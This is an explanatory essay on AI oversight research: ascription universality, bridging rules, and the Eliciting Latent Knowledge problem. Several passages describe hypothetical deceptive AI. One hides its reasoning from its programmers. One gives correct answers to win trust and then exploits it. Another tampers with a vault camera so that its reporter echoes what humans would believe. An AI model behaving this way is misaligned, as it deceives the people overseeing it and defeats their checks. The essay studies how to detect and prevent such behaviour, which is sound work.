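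Suppose C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If A[C] dominates C, the observer expects A[C] to know about any backdoor that would work. C might still succeed by luck, if it made an assumption that A[C] reasonably thought implausible but that turned out to be true. But the observer would have no reason to predict this.

This defence depends on the observer having good judgement. If she is easily persuaded by invalid arguments, she might trust an overseer that specialises in them, and the equation would hold even though the overseer was wrong.

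Even if the observer is sensible, A must know everything she knows for the equation to hold. Suppose she has just thought of a random number, X. Her expectation of X is the number itself, while A can only guess, so the equation fails. For the same reason, a debate judged by somebody else can be universal from Christiano's standpoint only if he believes the judge knows everything he does.

In the comments, a reader suggests a weaker condition. Once the observer knows A's estimate of X, further information about A and C should not change her expectation of X. This handles the random number, but a reply gives a counterexample, which can be restated with the weather. Suppose Ruth knows tomorrow's temperature will be 10 °C in Leeds and 20 °C in Madrid. The observer knows her own sister will be in Madrid, but Ruth thinks the sister is equally likely to be in either city. Ruth therefore estimates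 that the temperature where the sister will be is 15 °C. If the observer then learns Ruth's estimate for Madrid, she changes her expectation to 20 °C. The weaker condition therefore fails too, even though Ruth is an excellent forecaster.

Everyday trust is more limited than this. *Local Trust*, an essay about relying on experts, describes someone who uses a weather service's probabilities for decisions that depend on its expertise, and their own probabilities for everything else. If X were restricted to certain subjects, A wouldn't have to know the observer's random number. But the sister example shows that the restriction would also have to exclude quantities that combine A's expertise with the observer's private knowledge. Judging a plan may well involve such quantities.

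Christiano's plans run into this difficulty. If the people in HCH see only short, simple inputs, they can't use any knowledge that requires longer ones. HCH then can't be universal from the standpoint of a person with full knowledge, though it might be from that of someone who knows less.

A reader objects that people don't normally trust a standpoint less informed than their own. Christiano replies that if someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to produce good outcomes, a chemist should generally be pleased to hear it, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster that the chemist would have foreseen. This is only partly reassuring, because a chemist who can already see the disaster coming has no reason to ignore it. Christiano accepts that the need for such a claim shows a flaw in the definition. He hopes for a version based on justified belief instead of an observer's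 trust, but philosophers have long worked on similar problems without making the progress he would need.

Research on deference suggests a further difficulty. The most popular principles of deference, known as "Reflection" principles, become inconsistent when experts are *modest*, meaning less than certain that they deserve deference (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021, *Deference Done Better*).

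Christiano's equation has a similar form, which could cause trouble. Suppose Ruth's estimate of the chance of rain is 40%, but she is only 90% sure of X, the claim that her estimate is between 39% and 41%. An observer who learns that her estimate is in that range will be certain of X, while Ruth is not. Replacing X with a smooth version to avoid the paradox described earlier would still leave a gap. An overseer would therefore have to be almost certain what its own beliefs are, which seems a lot to expect of a large tree of people.

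*Deference done better* instead defines someone as deferring to an expert if they would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than their own. This definition may be closer to what informed oversight needs, because the observer only has to accept the overseer's choice between actions. But she would have to keep accepting that choice after learning what the agent believed.

### Beliefs that behaviour doesn't determine

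The commenter who objected that an interpreter prescribes beliefs instead of discovering them was evidently Stuart Armstrong, since the objection extends his result about preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Even someone who knew exactly what the agent would do in every situation could not work out R, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour.

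Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. If p and R explain the behaviour, then so do the opposite reward function, −R, and a planner −p that reverses whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel out. This describes an agent that wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always plans badly, and it is about as simple as the original explanation. Some even simpler explanations are plainly wrong, such as an agent that has no preferences and just behaves as it does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs assumptions about the agent's goals or reasoning that observation alone can't provide. (They describe the simplicity results as semi-formal, because they depend on choosing a reasonable programming language in which to measure simplicity.)

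Their theorem concerns preferences, and Armstrong's comment extends it to beliefs. The extension is plausible, because the same chess move can make sense for a player who wants to win and thinks the move is good, or for one who wants to lose and thinks it is bad.

Christiano doesn't reply directly, but his definition doesn't require anyone to pick the right ascription, and reversed beliefs don't make A's task harder. If one ascription gives White a 70% chance of winning and the reversed one gives 30%, an observer who knows either number can work out the other. An overseer that dominates one ascription therefore dominates both.

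Christiano also argues that a computation is hard to dominate only because of real work that makes its beliefs accurate. Someone could claim that a program for adding numbers has opinions about what pleases God, but these arbitrary beliefs wouldn't make the program any harder to dominate.

Armstrong's objection still applies to the word "reasonable". Somebody has to decide when an ascription is supplying knowledge itself instead of finding it in C, and this seems to require an assumption that no amount of observing C could provide.

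### A search hidden in training

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, which draws partly on points by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, Evan Hubinger considers an AI system that is trying to deceive its programmers. Its internal reasoning contains information that its answers leave out, so one could ascribe hidden beliefs to it. If the system were replaced with a lookup table of what it would have done in every situation, the table would take the same harmful actions without doing any reasoning. A procedure that looks only for beliefs in the system's reasoning would therefore detect no problem.

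Nobody expects an advanced AI system to be a giant table, but Hubinger thinks *distillation*, in which one system trains another to reproduce its behaviour, could produce something similar. The search for harmful actions would take place during training, and only its results would remain in the finished network's weights.

Hubinger uses a slightly different definition of universality, in which a single system is universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs one could ascribe to it. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* objects that a light-sensitive streetlight would qualify, because its only belief is about whether it is dark outside and it reveals that belief by switching on, yet it would be useless as an overseer. The suggested explanation is that Hubinger's definition describes a computation that is easy to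 dominate, while Christiano's describes the overseer. Christiano acknowledges the difference and thinks Hubinger's approach is probably better in the long run, although it is harder to use in this argument.

Christiano replies that the table is easy to dominate, but the overseer should have to dominate the training process that produced it, which may not be easy. He takes the same view of selection in general. Someone who tries enough computations may find one that happens to trick A, so the requirement should apply to the whole selection process. This answers the objection but makes the standard considerably harder to meet in practice. As Hubinger points out, even tools that made a finished network completely transparent might not be enough, because the overseer would also need to understand what happened during training.

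### Knowing the facts without knowing the mechanism

Wei Dai raised a different worry, that informed oversight may amount to reverse engineering if the overseer has to know everything that C knows. Iterated amplification would then be a restricted form of programming by hand, and it probably could not compete with ordinary machine learning, which can produce useful programs that nobody understands.

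Christiano answered that the overseer needs to understand what facts the model knows, which is less demanding than understanding everything the model does. Linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, but running a regression is much easier than designing the formula by hand. A universal overseer can accept the fitted formula because it works, without having to explain every number in it.

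An overseer has to do more when the same method also supports claims that nobody can check. Christiano gives the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for his intuition. If proofs confirmed many of Ramanujan's intuitions, people could come to trust his intuitions about theorems that nobody had proved. "His intuitions are correct" is a simpler hypothesis than "his intuitions are correct only where someone can check them", so it starts with a higher probability.

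Wei Dai replied that the second hypothesis might still have a probability of almost 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relied on many such judgements. Even if each judgement had only a 5% chance of error, 20 independent judgements would have a 64% chance of including at least one mistake. Christiano questioned where the 50% came from and thought such errors would probably not be catastrophic on their own. He was more worried about a process that gives correct answers to earn people's trust and plans to exploit that trust later. An overseer would have to know about that plan to dominate the process, and the record of correct answers wouldn't reveal it.

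## Four kinds of computation that test universality

An overseer dominates a computation if an observer would always trust the overseer's beliefs over the computation's. How hard this is depends on how the computation reaches its conclusions. *Towards formalizing universality* considers four kinds of computation: those that make deductions from axioms, simulate physics, reason in a way that no person would, or design another reasoner. The overseer is HCH, the idealised tree of people. Christiano calls this discussion extremely informal.

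In deduction, simulation and alien reasoning, the computation C searches for a program f that correctly predicts answers to a set of historical questions, then uses f to answer new ones. Training a neural network and then running it works the same way. Christiano thinks this pattern may be so central that the definition of universality should focus entirely on it. He keeps the definition general partly because selection can also happen inside a larger process. For example, in a large enough group of people, some ideas spread and others die out, and the surviving ideas might form systems with beliefs of their own.

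### Deduction from learned axioms

Suppose the historical questions are about poker games. The program f answers each one by making a few deductions from the facts of the hand and a list of axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If the deductions rule out some answers, f gives one of those that remain. In this case we can easily say what C believes, by ascribing to it every statement that f deduces. An observer would expect these statements to be informative, since C chose f for its accuracy.

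HCH could learn the same things if it had access to the historical questions and answers. It would follow f's deductions and find that the axioms make the recorded answers probable. By Bayes' theorem, a hypothesis's probability depends on its initial probability and how well it predicted the data, so the axioms would become probable too. HCH could then accept them and repeat f's deductions about a new hand.

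We can measure these probabilities in *bits*. A hypothesis with a complexity of n bits starts with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so more complicated hypotheses start out less probable. The hypothesis gains one bit of evidence each time it makes an observation twice as probable as it would otherwise have been. Once it has gained more than n bits, it is more likely than the alternative without it.

Suppose the axiom about Bob takes 20 bits to encode. He bluffs half the time, and his eyes twitch on 60% of his bluffs and 20% of his honest bets. A twitch therefore raises the chance of a bluff from 50% to 75%, and the absence of a twitch lowers it to 33%. Using the axiom saves about 0.12 bits per hand on average, so the total savings equal the axiom's length after about 160 hands.

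The poker record is weaker evidence about anything outside poker. If Bob's eyes twitch while he tells a doctor about his health, f will deduce that he is probably lying, though a bright light may be causing the twitch. HCH has a good chance of noticing this mistake because the axiom is in English. But a search might find axioms that refer to quantities nobody recognises. Christiano points out that HCH would then have to translate them, which is the same work that a simulation requires.

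### Alice and Bob, atom by atom

Suppose instead that f answers a question by setting up a physical situation, running a model of its dynamics forward and working out the answer from the resulting state. HCH can also calculate the model's consequences, and if these match the recorded answers, it can conclude that the dynamics are accurate, as it did with the axioms.

This doesn't give HCH every belief one could ascribe to C. If f simulates every atom in a room with Alice and Bob, the simulated state includes what they are doing and thinking. Christiano assumes some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about these things to C, so HCH has to work them out from the atoms.

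Christiano's remedy is to search for the missing rules. HCH would treat each possible bridging rule as a hypothesis and accept those that the evidence supports. A hypothesis can gain support if it explains recorded facts, or if the simulated events, once translated, obey known regularities.

### What a bridging rule costs and saves

The office simulator shows how much difference the records make. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded ratings from staff. Without a rule for speech, the overseer gives the actual rating a probability of 25% on average. A rule that turns simulated pressure waves into words raises this to 50%, which saves one bit per rating. The costs in this table are also made up:

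| Bridging rule | Cost in bits | Records | Bits saved | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person says | 40 | 1,000 ratings | 1,000 | +960 |
| Whether somebody bribed the person | 60 | No bribes | 0 | −60 |
| Whether somebody bribed the person | 60 | 200 documented payments | 200 | +140 |

The speech rule starts with a probability of about one in a trillion, but 40 ratings make up for that, and after 50 the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to 1. The bribery rule starts at about one in 10¹⁸ and stays there if nobody has ever recorded a bribe. Another million ratings wouldn't change that. Bribes affect ratings, but the simulated pressure waves already reflect this effect, and the speech rule predicts the rating from those waves. Once the overseer has the speech rule, knowing about the bribe doesn't improve any prediction it can check.

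With 200 documented payments, the bribery rule saves more bits than it takes to state, since the first 60 cases are enough to offset its length. But a rule for "somebody would find evidence of a bribe" would save just as many bits on those 200 cases, and it would be preferred if it were simpler.

The overseer may not need records of bribes if it can build a bribery rule from parts. Shop receipts could support a rule for money changing hands, and diaries could support one for what people remember. The overseer already knows that a bribe is a payment in return for a favour, so it would no longer need most of the 60 bits once it had rules for payments, favours and one thing being done in return for another. The last rule is the hard one, because it depends on what the two people understood at the time.

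Known regularities could help with that. Suppose the overseer has a candidate rule for "Alice understands that the money is for her rating". If the rule is right, simulated people who satisfy it should usually be able to explain the arrangement to a friend they trust and be annoyed if the money doesn't arrive. If a correct rule passes nearly all such tests and an incorrect rule passes each with probability one half, then 80 independent tests save almost 80 bits without anyone having recorded a bribe. This assumes that the overseer can describe the tests to the simulator. The tests also can't separate the right concept from a similar one that passes them all, such as "Alice feels that she owes her colleague something".

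The overseer has to find a rule before testing it. There are about 10¹⁸ possible 60-bit descriptions, and every ten extra bits multiply that number by about 1,000. Christiano hopes searching for a bridging hypothesis won't be much harder than C's original search for the physics. C selected the physics because it helps explain high-level facts, so f must already encode part of the correspondence between atoms and those facts.

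This argument works well for speech, because a program that correctly answers "What will Alice say?" must contain some way of getting from atoms to words, and HCH could look for it in the program. The argument is weaker for bribery if none of the historical questions were about bribes, because f could answer them all without containing anything that identifies bribes. It also doesn't apply to a simulator that somebody wrote by hand from known physics.

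### A matrix with unlabelled rows

Christiano's example of alien reasoning is a program that always makes the same kind of forecast, such as the probability that the stock market will go up today. The program finds the square table of numbers, or *matrix*, with the largest log determinant among those that satisfy certain constraints, and outputs one entry of this matrix as its forecast. The program contains no description of what the rows and columns mean.

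Under the intended interpretation, each row and its matching column stand for the same statement. An entry is the probability that the row's statement and the column's statement are both true, so the diagonal entries are the probabilities of single statements.

The simplest useful matrix has one row for something known to be true and one for "the market rises", which has probability p. Its top-left entry is 1 and the other three are p. Its determinant is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two, which is p − p². The determinant and its logarithm are both largest at p = 1/2, so with no other information, the program forecasts a 50% chance that the market rises.

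Now add the statement "the central bank cuts interest rates", with probability q, and suppose the context implies that a cut would certainly make the market rise. A cut and a rise then occur together whenever a cut occurs, so the probability of both is q:

| | Known to be true | Market rises | Rates cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known to be true** | 1 | p | q |
| **Market rises** | p | p | q |
| **Rates cut** | q | q | q |

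The determinant is (1 − p)(p − q)q. These three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. This gives q = 1/3 and p = 2/3, and the forecast rises to 67%. A person could get the same answer by treating the three possible outcomes (no rise, a rise without a cut, and a rise with a cut) as equally likely.

The largest determinant no longer agrees with counting if another statement, such as "oil prices fall", would also guarantee a rise. The largest determinant gives p = 3/4, while counting gives a forecast of 80%, because the market rises in four of the five possible outcomes. Neither figure is obviously correct, but a person reasoning in the usual way would be unlikely to arrive at 75%.

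Christiano also requires the matrix to be *positive semidefinite*. Each statement has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The square of any weighted sum of these values can't have a negative average, so the matrix must not imply one. This rules out some impossible beliefs. For example, three statements can't each have a probability of 1/2 if no two of them are ever true together, because adding their values, subtracting 1 and squaring the result would give an average of −1/2.

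The method maximises the determinant of the covariance matrix because, for Gaussian variables (which follow a bell curve), filling in missing covariances this way also maximises entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Matrix Completion by the Principle of Parsimony* (2010) attributes this observation to Dempster. *Maximum Entropy Kernels for System Identification* (2014) quotes him describing maximum entropy as a search for "maximum simplicity of explanation". If nothing specifies how two Gaussian variables are related, the method makes them independent given the others. Similarly, in the oil example, a rate cut and a fall in oil prices each have a 50% chance on days when the market rises, and both happen on 25% of those days, as they would if they were independent.

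A closely related method worked well in *Semidefinite relaxations for approximate inference on graphs with cycles*, where Wainwright and Jordan used it to estimate the probabilities of 16 linked yes-or-no variables, few enough to calculate the exact answers for comparison. They ran 100 trials on each of 12 kinds of problem. The median error for each kind was between 0.010 and 0.041, compared with between 0.003 and 0.550 for sum-product, a widely used method. Sum-product did slightly better on three of the 12 kinds, where the links between variables were weak. The comparison leaves out trials in which sum-product didn't settle on an answer. Unlike the overseer, though, Wainwright and Jordan knew what every row meant.

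### Trusting the matrix without a theory of it

Someone who knew about entropy could explain why the matrix should contain sensible beliefs. Christiano chose the example partly for this reason, but he doesn't think a universal overseer can rely on such an explanation. Finding the explanation is a separate problem from finding f and may be much harder. An explanation that people could follow might also be much longer than f, so even a debate between perfect debaters might need more rounds to present it. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clear argument in its favour. Even in this example, he says, the method's success would be largely an empirical fact rather than a consequence of simple theorems.

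The overseer therefore has to learn from f's record. Learning that the forecasts are good is fairly easy, because someone can compare each one with what the market did. Working out what the other rows mean and whether to trust them is much harder. Christiano sees no way to relate the rows to the world except by searching over possible interpretations, which he again hopes isn't much harder than finding f.

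Even the right interpretation may give strange results. *A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning* discusses a similar matrix from Christiano's earlier work on assigning probabilities to logical sentences. Suppose three sentences each have a probability of 1/3, and any two of them are almost never true together. They are like three suspects when it is nearly certain that exactly one is guilty. If we treat the truth values as Gaussian variables and then learn that the first two suspects are both guilty, the probability that the third is guilty comes out close to −1. This happens because the method treats it as nearly certain that the three values add up to 1, so it offsets the extra guilty suspect with a negative value. An overseer that translated each row correctly would still have to recognise when the numbers were no longer meaningful.

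### The "two for one" argument

A Bayesian overseer would soon accept that f makes good forecasts, because that would explain why so many of its forecasts are correct. But this claim is complex, since stating it requires describing f and all its constraints. The overseer therefore has reason to look for a simpler explanation that implies the same thing.

Interpreting the rows could shorten the description of f's constraints. Suppose f has 100 rows and 600 constraints, each involving three rows. Specifying one row out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so listing the constraints takes about 12,000 bits. Giving each row a meaning takes only 3,000 bits, at 30 bits a row. The overseer can then derive the constraints from facts it already knows, such as how rate cuts affect the market. This saves about 9,000 bits, even if nobody has checked most of the rows against the world.

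This explains the constraints but not why the forecasts are good. The overseer could add a separate claim that maximising the determinant under these constraints happens to produce accurate forecasts. Or it could suppose that, under this interpretation, matrices with higher determinants tend to describe the real world. Christiano calls the second option a "2-for-1" because it explains both why f's optimisation respects what people know about the world and why it leads to good predictions. If separate explanations take 150 bits each and the combined one takes 200, the combined one is 100 bits shorter. The combined explanation also applies to the whole matrix, so an overseer that accepts it can learn what f implies about interest rates and oil as well as the market.

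Christiano hopes that the combined explanation wins exactly when people would believe, after reflection, that the interpretation captures reality. If they would be unsure, he hopes the overseer would be too.

The argument depends on the combined explanation taking fewer bits, which nobody has shown. The explanation may also be false if taken literally. In the oil example, the largest determinant gives 75%, but the market might rise on 80% of such days. The overseer would have to settle for "matrices with higher determinants are roughly right", and specifying how rough the match is would take more bits.

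Another difficulty is that an incorrect interpretation may explain the constraints just as well. If we swap the labels "rates cut" and "oil prices fall", every constraint in that example still holds and the forecast is still 75%. Data from days when the bank had already announced a cut could show which label is correct, because f would then treat one of the two rows as known to be true. But a matrix about Alice's office might have one row for "a colleague paid for the rating" and another for "the rating was a favour to a friend". If nobody had ever recorded either, we might have no data to distinguish them.

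The argument also lacks a formal theory. The constraints on f's matrix are facts about a program, which a reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out without observing anything. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all such facts, so it can't treat them as evidence that needs explaining. *New report* (2014), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Christiano's earlier work on this problem, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and relaxes the consistency requirement for reasoners with limited computing power. But he says he has no formal version of Bayesian reasoning that really applies to the matrix. He calls his discussion "pretty speculative", though it makes him a lot more optimistic that a careful Bayesian could dominate C.

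In 2021 he tried to turn a similar idea into a training method. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* supposes that it takes a trillion bits to specify a world model and another 10,000 bits to specify how to translate it honestly into natural language. Specifying how to predict what people would say takes only 1,000 extra bits, because the world model already contains people. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour predicting people's answers by 9,000 bits.

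Christiano proposes learning the honest translation before filling in the details of how people behave. Training would then keep only those models of people whose answers agree with the translation on a reliable set of questions. If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people does so, this requirement saves 10,000 bits, enough to offset the bits used to specify the honest translation.

This would only produce a tie, and Christiano doesn't believe the method could create a preference for honesty. He suggests breaking the tie with extra questions that people often get wrong but a more careful process can answer correctly. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of further work with him, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to fix some of them.

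Christiano himself raised one problem that applies directly to bridging rules. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* argues that the correct correspondence between an AI's world model and a person's may be more complicated than an indirect one, which generates the video a camera would record and works out what the person would infer from it. The two give the same answers as long as the video isn't misleading, so a search biased toward simplicity could choose the indirect one, which fails when somebody tampers with the camera. Christiano isn't very confident that the indirect one would be simpler. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* records an incomplete attempt to solve the problem in a simple grid world.

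### Ramanujan's unproved claims

Choosing whether to trust all of f's matrix or only its forecasts is like Christiano's example of choosing whether to trust Ramanujan's intuitions where nobody has a proof. The existing proofs are equally probable whether his intuitions are correct in general or only where someone can check them. More proofs therefore don't change the odds between these hypotheses, which depend on how many extra bits are needed to add "only where someone can check them".

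If the restriction takes 10 extra bits to specify, the restricted hypothesis has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If it takes half a bit, the probability is 41%. The probability could be almost 50%, as Wei Dai worries, only if the restriction takes almost no extra bits.

Ramanujan's intuition should be fairly unlikely to work only for claims that later mathematicians would manage to prove, because he couldn't have known which ones those would be. Such a restriction would be more likely if there were an obvious reason for it. If he had developed his intuition by calculating thousands of examples, for instance, it might work well for formulas that one can calculate and badly for everything else. Similarly, a bribery rule fitted to documented payments might work only for bribes that leave evidence.

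The "two for one" argument can be seen as making the restriction harder to maintain. If f's matrix were accurate only in the entry that people check, the overseer would still have to explain why hundreds of constraints on the other entries fit what it knows about the world. This seems to be the argument's main strength. The argument doesn't protect against a process that tells the truth until people trust it, since such a process could also satisfy the constraints.

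### A reasoner that designs another reasoner

People sometimes trust a method that has no track record. Programmers often expect their code to work after only modest testing because they know why it should. Christiano describes an automated mathematician that searches for proofs and accepts only those that pass a proof checker. Someone who understood this design would believe its theorems without first seeing thousands of successes, though experience supports some of the assumptions behind that belief. A trained AI agent might likewise start with strategies that worked in training, then reason its way to new ones and adopt them with little or no testing. The overseer would then have few or no past results from which to learn to trust the new strategies.

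Suppose C contains a process f that designs a new reasoner, g. An observer trusts g because she trusts f and f expects g to work. An overseer that dominates f knows whatever f knows, including any good reasons for expecting g to work, so it will expect g to work too. It then has to dominate g. This is the original problem again, except that the overseer can now use f's knowledge as well as the observer's. Christiano thinks this will probably succeed unless the overseer's method depended closely on the details of the observer's original beliefs.

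That condition could fail if f invents new concepts. Suppose HCH dominates f by translating f's axioms into English, and f then designs g using an idea that has no short translation. The people in HCH might be able to repeat f's reasons step by step but unable to use them to interpret what g does.

The argument also requires f to have reasons that the overseer can learn. If f produced g by trying millions of programs and keeping the one with the highest score, f knows only that g scored well. The overseer would again have to infer g's beliefs from its record, as with the matrix. This could realistically happen, since people already make neural networks by search, and an AI system that designed its successor might do the same.

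Christiano expects a full argument for universality to need both statistical inference from a method's record and this way of passing on reasons. He is tentatively optimistic about agents that design new agents, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work". His ranking seems right, because the overseer can learn from a designer that understands its design. A program found by blind search may have no reasons behind it beyond its correct answers, and the overseer may not be able to tell from those answers what else the program has represented.

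## Why training on answers humans can check may not be enough

People could try to train a component to apply bridging rules instead of searching for the rules by hand. They would ask it questions, reward it for correct answers where they know the truth, and hope that its answers are also correct where they don't. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, examines how this could fail. *Latent knowledge* here means the facts that a model uses to make predictions but that don't appear in its output.

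### The diamond and the camera

The report describes a hypothetical high-security vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for anyone to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The system's main component is a *predictor*, a network that takes the first part of a video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search then picks the actions whose predicted video gets the highest rating from this second model.

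Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, and another might make the camera show a picture of the room. The predicted video looks fine in both cases. But the predictor could hardly get the video right without accounting for the picture, just as the office simulator could not predict Alice's rating without accounting for the bribe.

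A *reporter* is an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in English. In the simplest training strategy, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can understand everything that happens, including its clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. They answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. People then use the reporter to check the plans of a much more capable AI.

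### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what and probabilities describe how strongly. Knowing the values of some variables lets you infer the others. The predictor's variables might include the voltage on a particular wire, while the people's include the location of the diamond.

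A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred about the situation into the people's variables. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

Suppose that a fooled camera shows a recording of the diamond whatever is in the room. The answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" are then:

| Diamond | Camera | Video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
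|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Honest | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Honest | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Present | Fooled | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Fooled | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The person is right in the first three cases, though only by luck in the third, and the two reporters agree in all three. The two disagree in the fourth, which is the theft that the reporter is supposed to reveal. If the question were whether the camera shows the real room, they would also disagree in the third case.

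If every label in the training set is correct, both reporters get a perfect score. Scott Alexander's introduction, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, points out that such training does not favor an AI that tells the truth over one that says what the questioner believes. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.) The reporter that training produces then depends on the *inductive bias* of gradient descent, which is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

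Incorrect labels make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator, rather than leaving the two tied. Suppose a training set of 10,000 labels includes 10 thefts that fooled the person labelling them. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, and the direct translator matches 9,990.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they see several ways to reduce it. For example, trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and discard the label if the person becomes unsure. They could also find the few labels that most affect what the reporter learns and recheck them. Christiano and colleagues think an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable. This seems optimistic, since a theft that fools every labeller would look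 to all of them as if nothing had been stolen.

### A game between a builder and a breaker

The rest of the report is structured as a game. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people label the data. The builder says what reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter the strategy could produce instead. The builder must then either show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or propose something else.

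To win, the breaker needs a case in which the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing that it is wrong. The best sign of this knowledge is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that the event did not happen. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but someone replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case and doesn't count.

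The report also considers people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter may answer that miasma was present, without having to teach anyone about viruses, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. The same answer would be wrong if someone had poisoned the guests.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, so they rely on judgement. This works well enough for rejecting strategies, because the failures they describe are obvious. It would be less satisfactory for accepting one, since nobody could prove that a reporter reveals everything the model knows without defining what it means for a model to know something.

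The breaker also doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works for systems at about human level might stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. But they exclude some silly failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana", which they expect to be prevented by ordinary *regularisation* (discouraging unnecessarily odd solutions during training).

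### Giving the labellers more information

In the builder's first improvement, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer would give the wrong answer and be penalized for not matching the operator's label.

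The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for everything a person could think of, including all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would miss the operator's trick only if the predictor had missed it too, in which case the direct translator would also be wrong. It would still fail later if the AI system found an attack based on something no person knows, such as a property of transistors that lets innocent-looking actions corrupt the computer's memory.

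The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people about transistors. Debate and iterated amplification might let people learn from assistants more capable than themselves, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work perfectly. The breaker replies that gradient descent might acquire some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than people can by forming and testing hypotheses, even with help. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does, which could take far more compute to train.

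This matters because the report's goal is a *competitive* solution, one that needs only slightly more computation than building the same system without a reporter. If it cost £100 million to train the predictor and £10 billion to teach people everything it had learned, few developers would pay for that. With a smaller budget, people would learn only part of what the predictor had learned. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed people the budget allows, matching all of their labels and missing any attack they would miss.

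The third improvement, *imitative generalisation*, is meant to give people the benefits of gradient descent directly. The builder trains a model to predict what people would forecast if they changed their picture of the world in a given way. The builder then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. People adopt the change that scores best and use their new picture to operate the vault and label the results.

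### A better model with no diamonds in it

The breaker's reply to imitative generalisation is *ontology mismatch*. The builder hopes that people will add facts about transistors to their picture of the world and keep their concepts of diamonds and robbers. But the model that makes the best forecasts might have no variable for a diamond. People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen the diamond. They might be even worse off if the new model had a variable labelled "diamond" that stood for something else.

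In the earlier rounds, the labellers could have labelled better with more information. Now they have a model that contains everything relevant, but they have no bridging rule for using it. The employer with the atom-by-atom simulator of Alice's office had the same problem.

Christiano and colleagues think the builder can keep going at this point. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, along with the software that turns it into video. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But once we could run it and watch each step, we might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to people and chairs. The right correspondence might even be obvious once somebody found it.

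The builder's difficulty is explaining how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model the breaker might choose. Christiano tried to solve the same problem for the unlabelled matrix with his "two for one" argument. If the builder just searches for a correspondence that gives believable answers, the search may return a human simulator again.

The report uses "ontology identification" specifically for cases where the predictor reasons with an unfamiliar probabilistic model that somehow corresponds to the human one. A predictor could also be hard to question because it runs its own learning or planning processes, which might contain further hidden knowledge. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

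### Penalties for complexity and computation

If labels can't distinguish the two reporters, the builder can try to use differences in how they work. Training would then minimise the sum of the reporter's errors and a penalty that is higher for human simulators.

A penalty on complexity may favor a direct translator over a human simulator only while the predictor is small. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the vault, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. But those definitions may keep getting longer as the predictor grows, while the human simulator stays the same size.

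The report makes this precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and think in terms of a few kinds of object with typical sizes and movements. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while a human simulator stores people's rules for how the objects behave.

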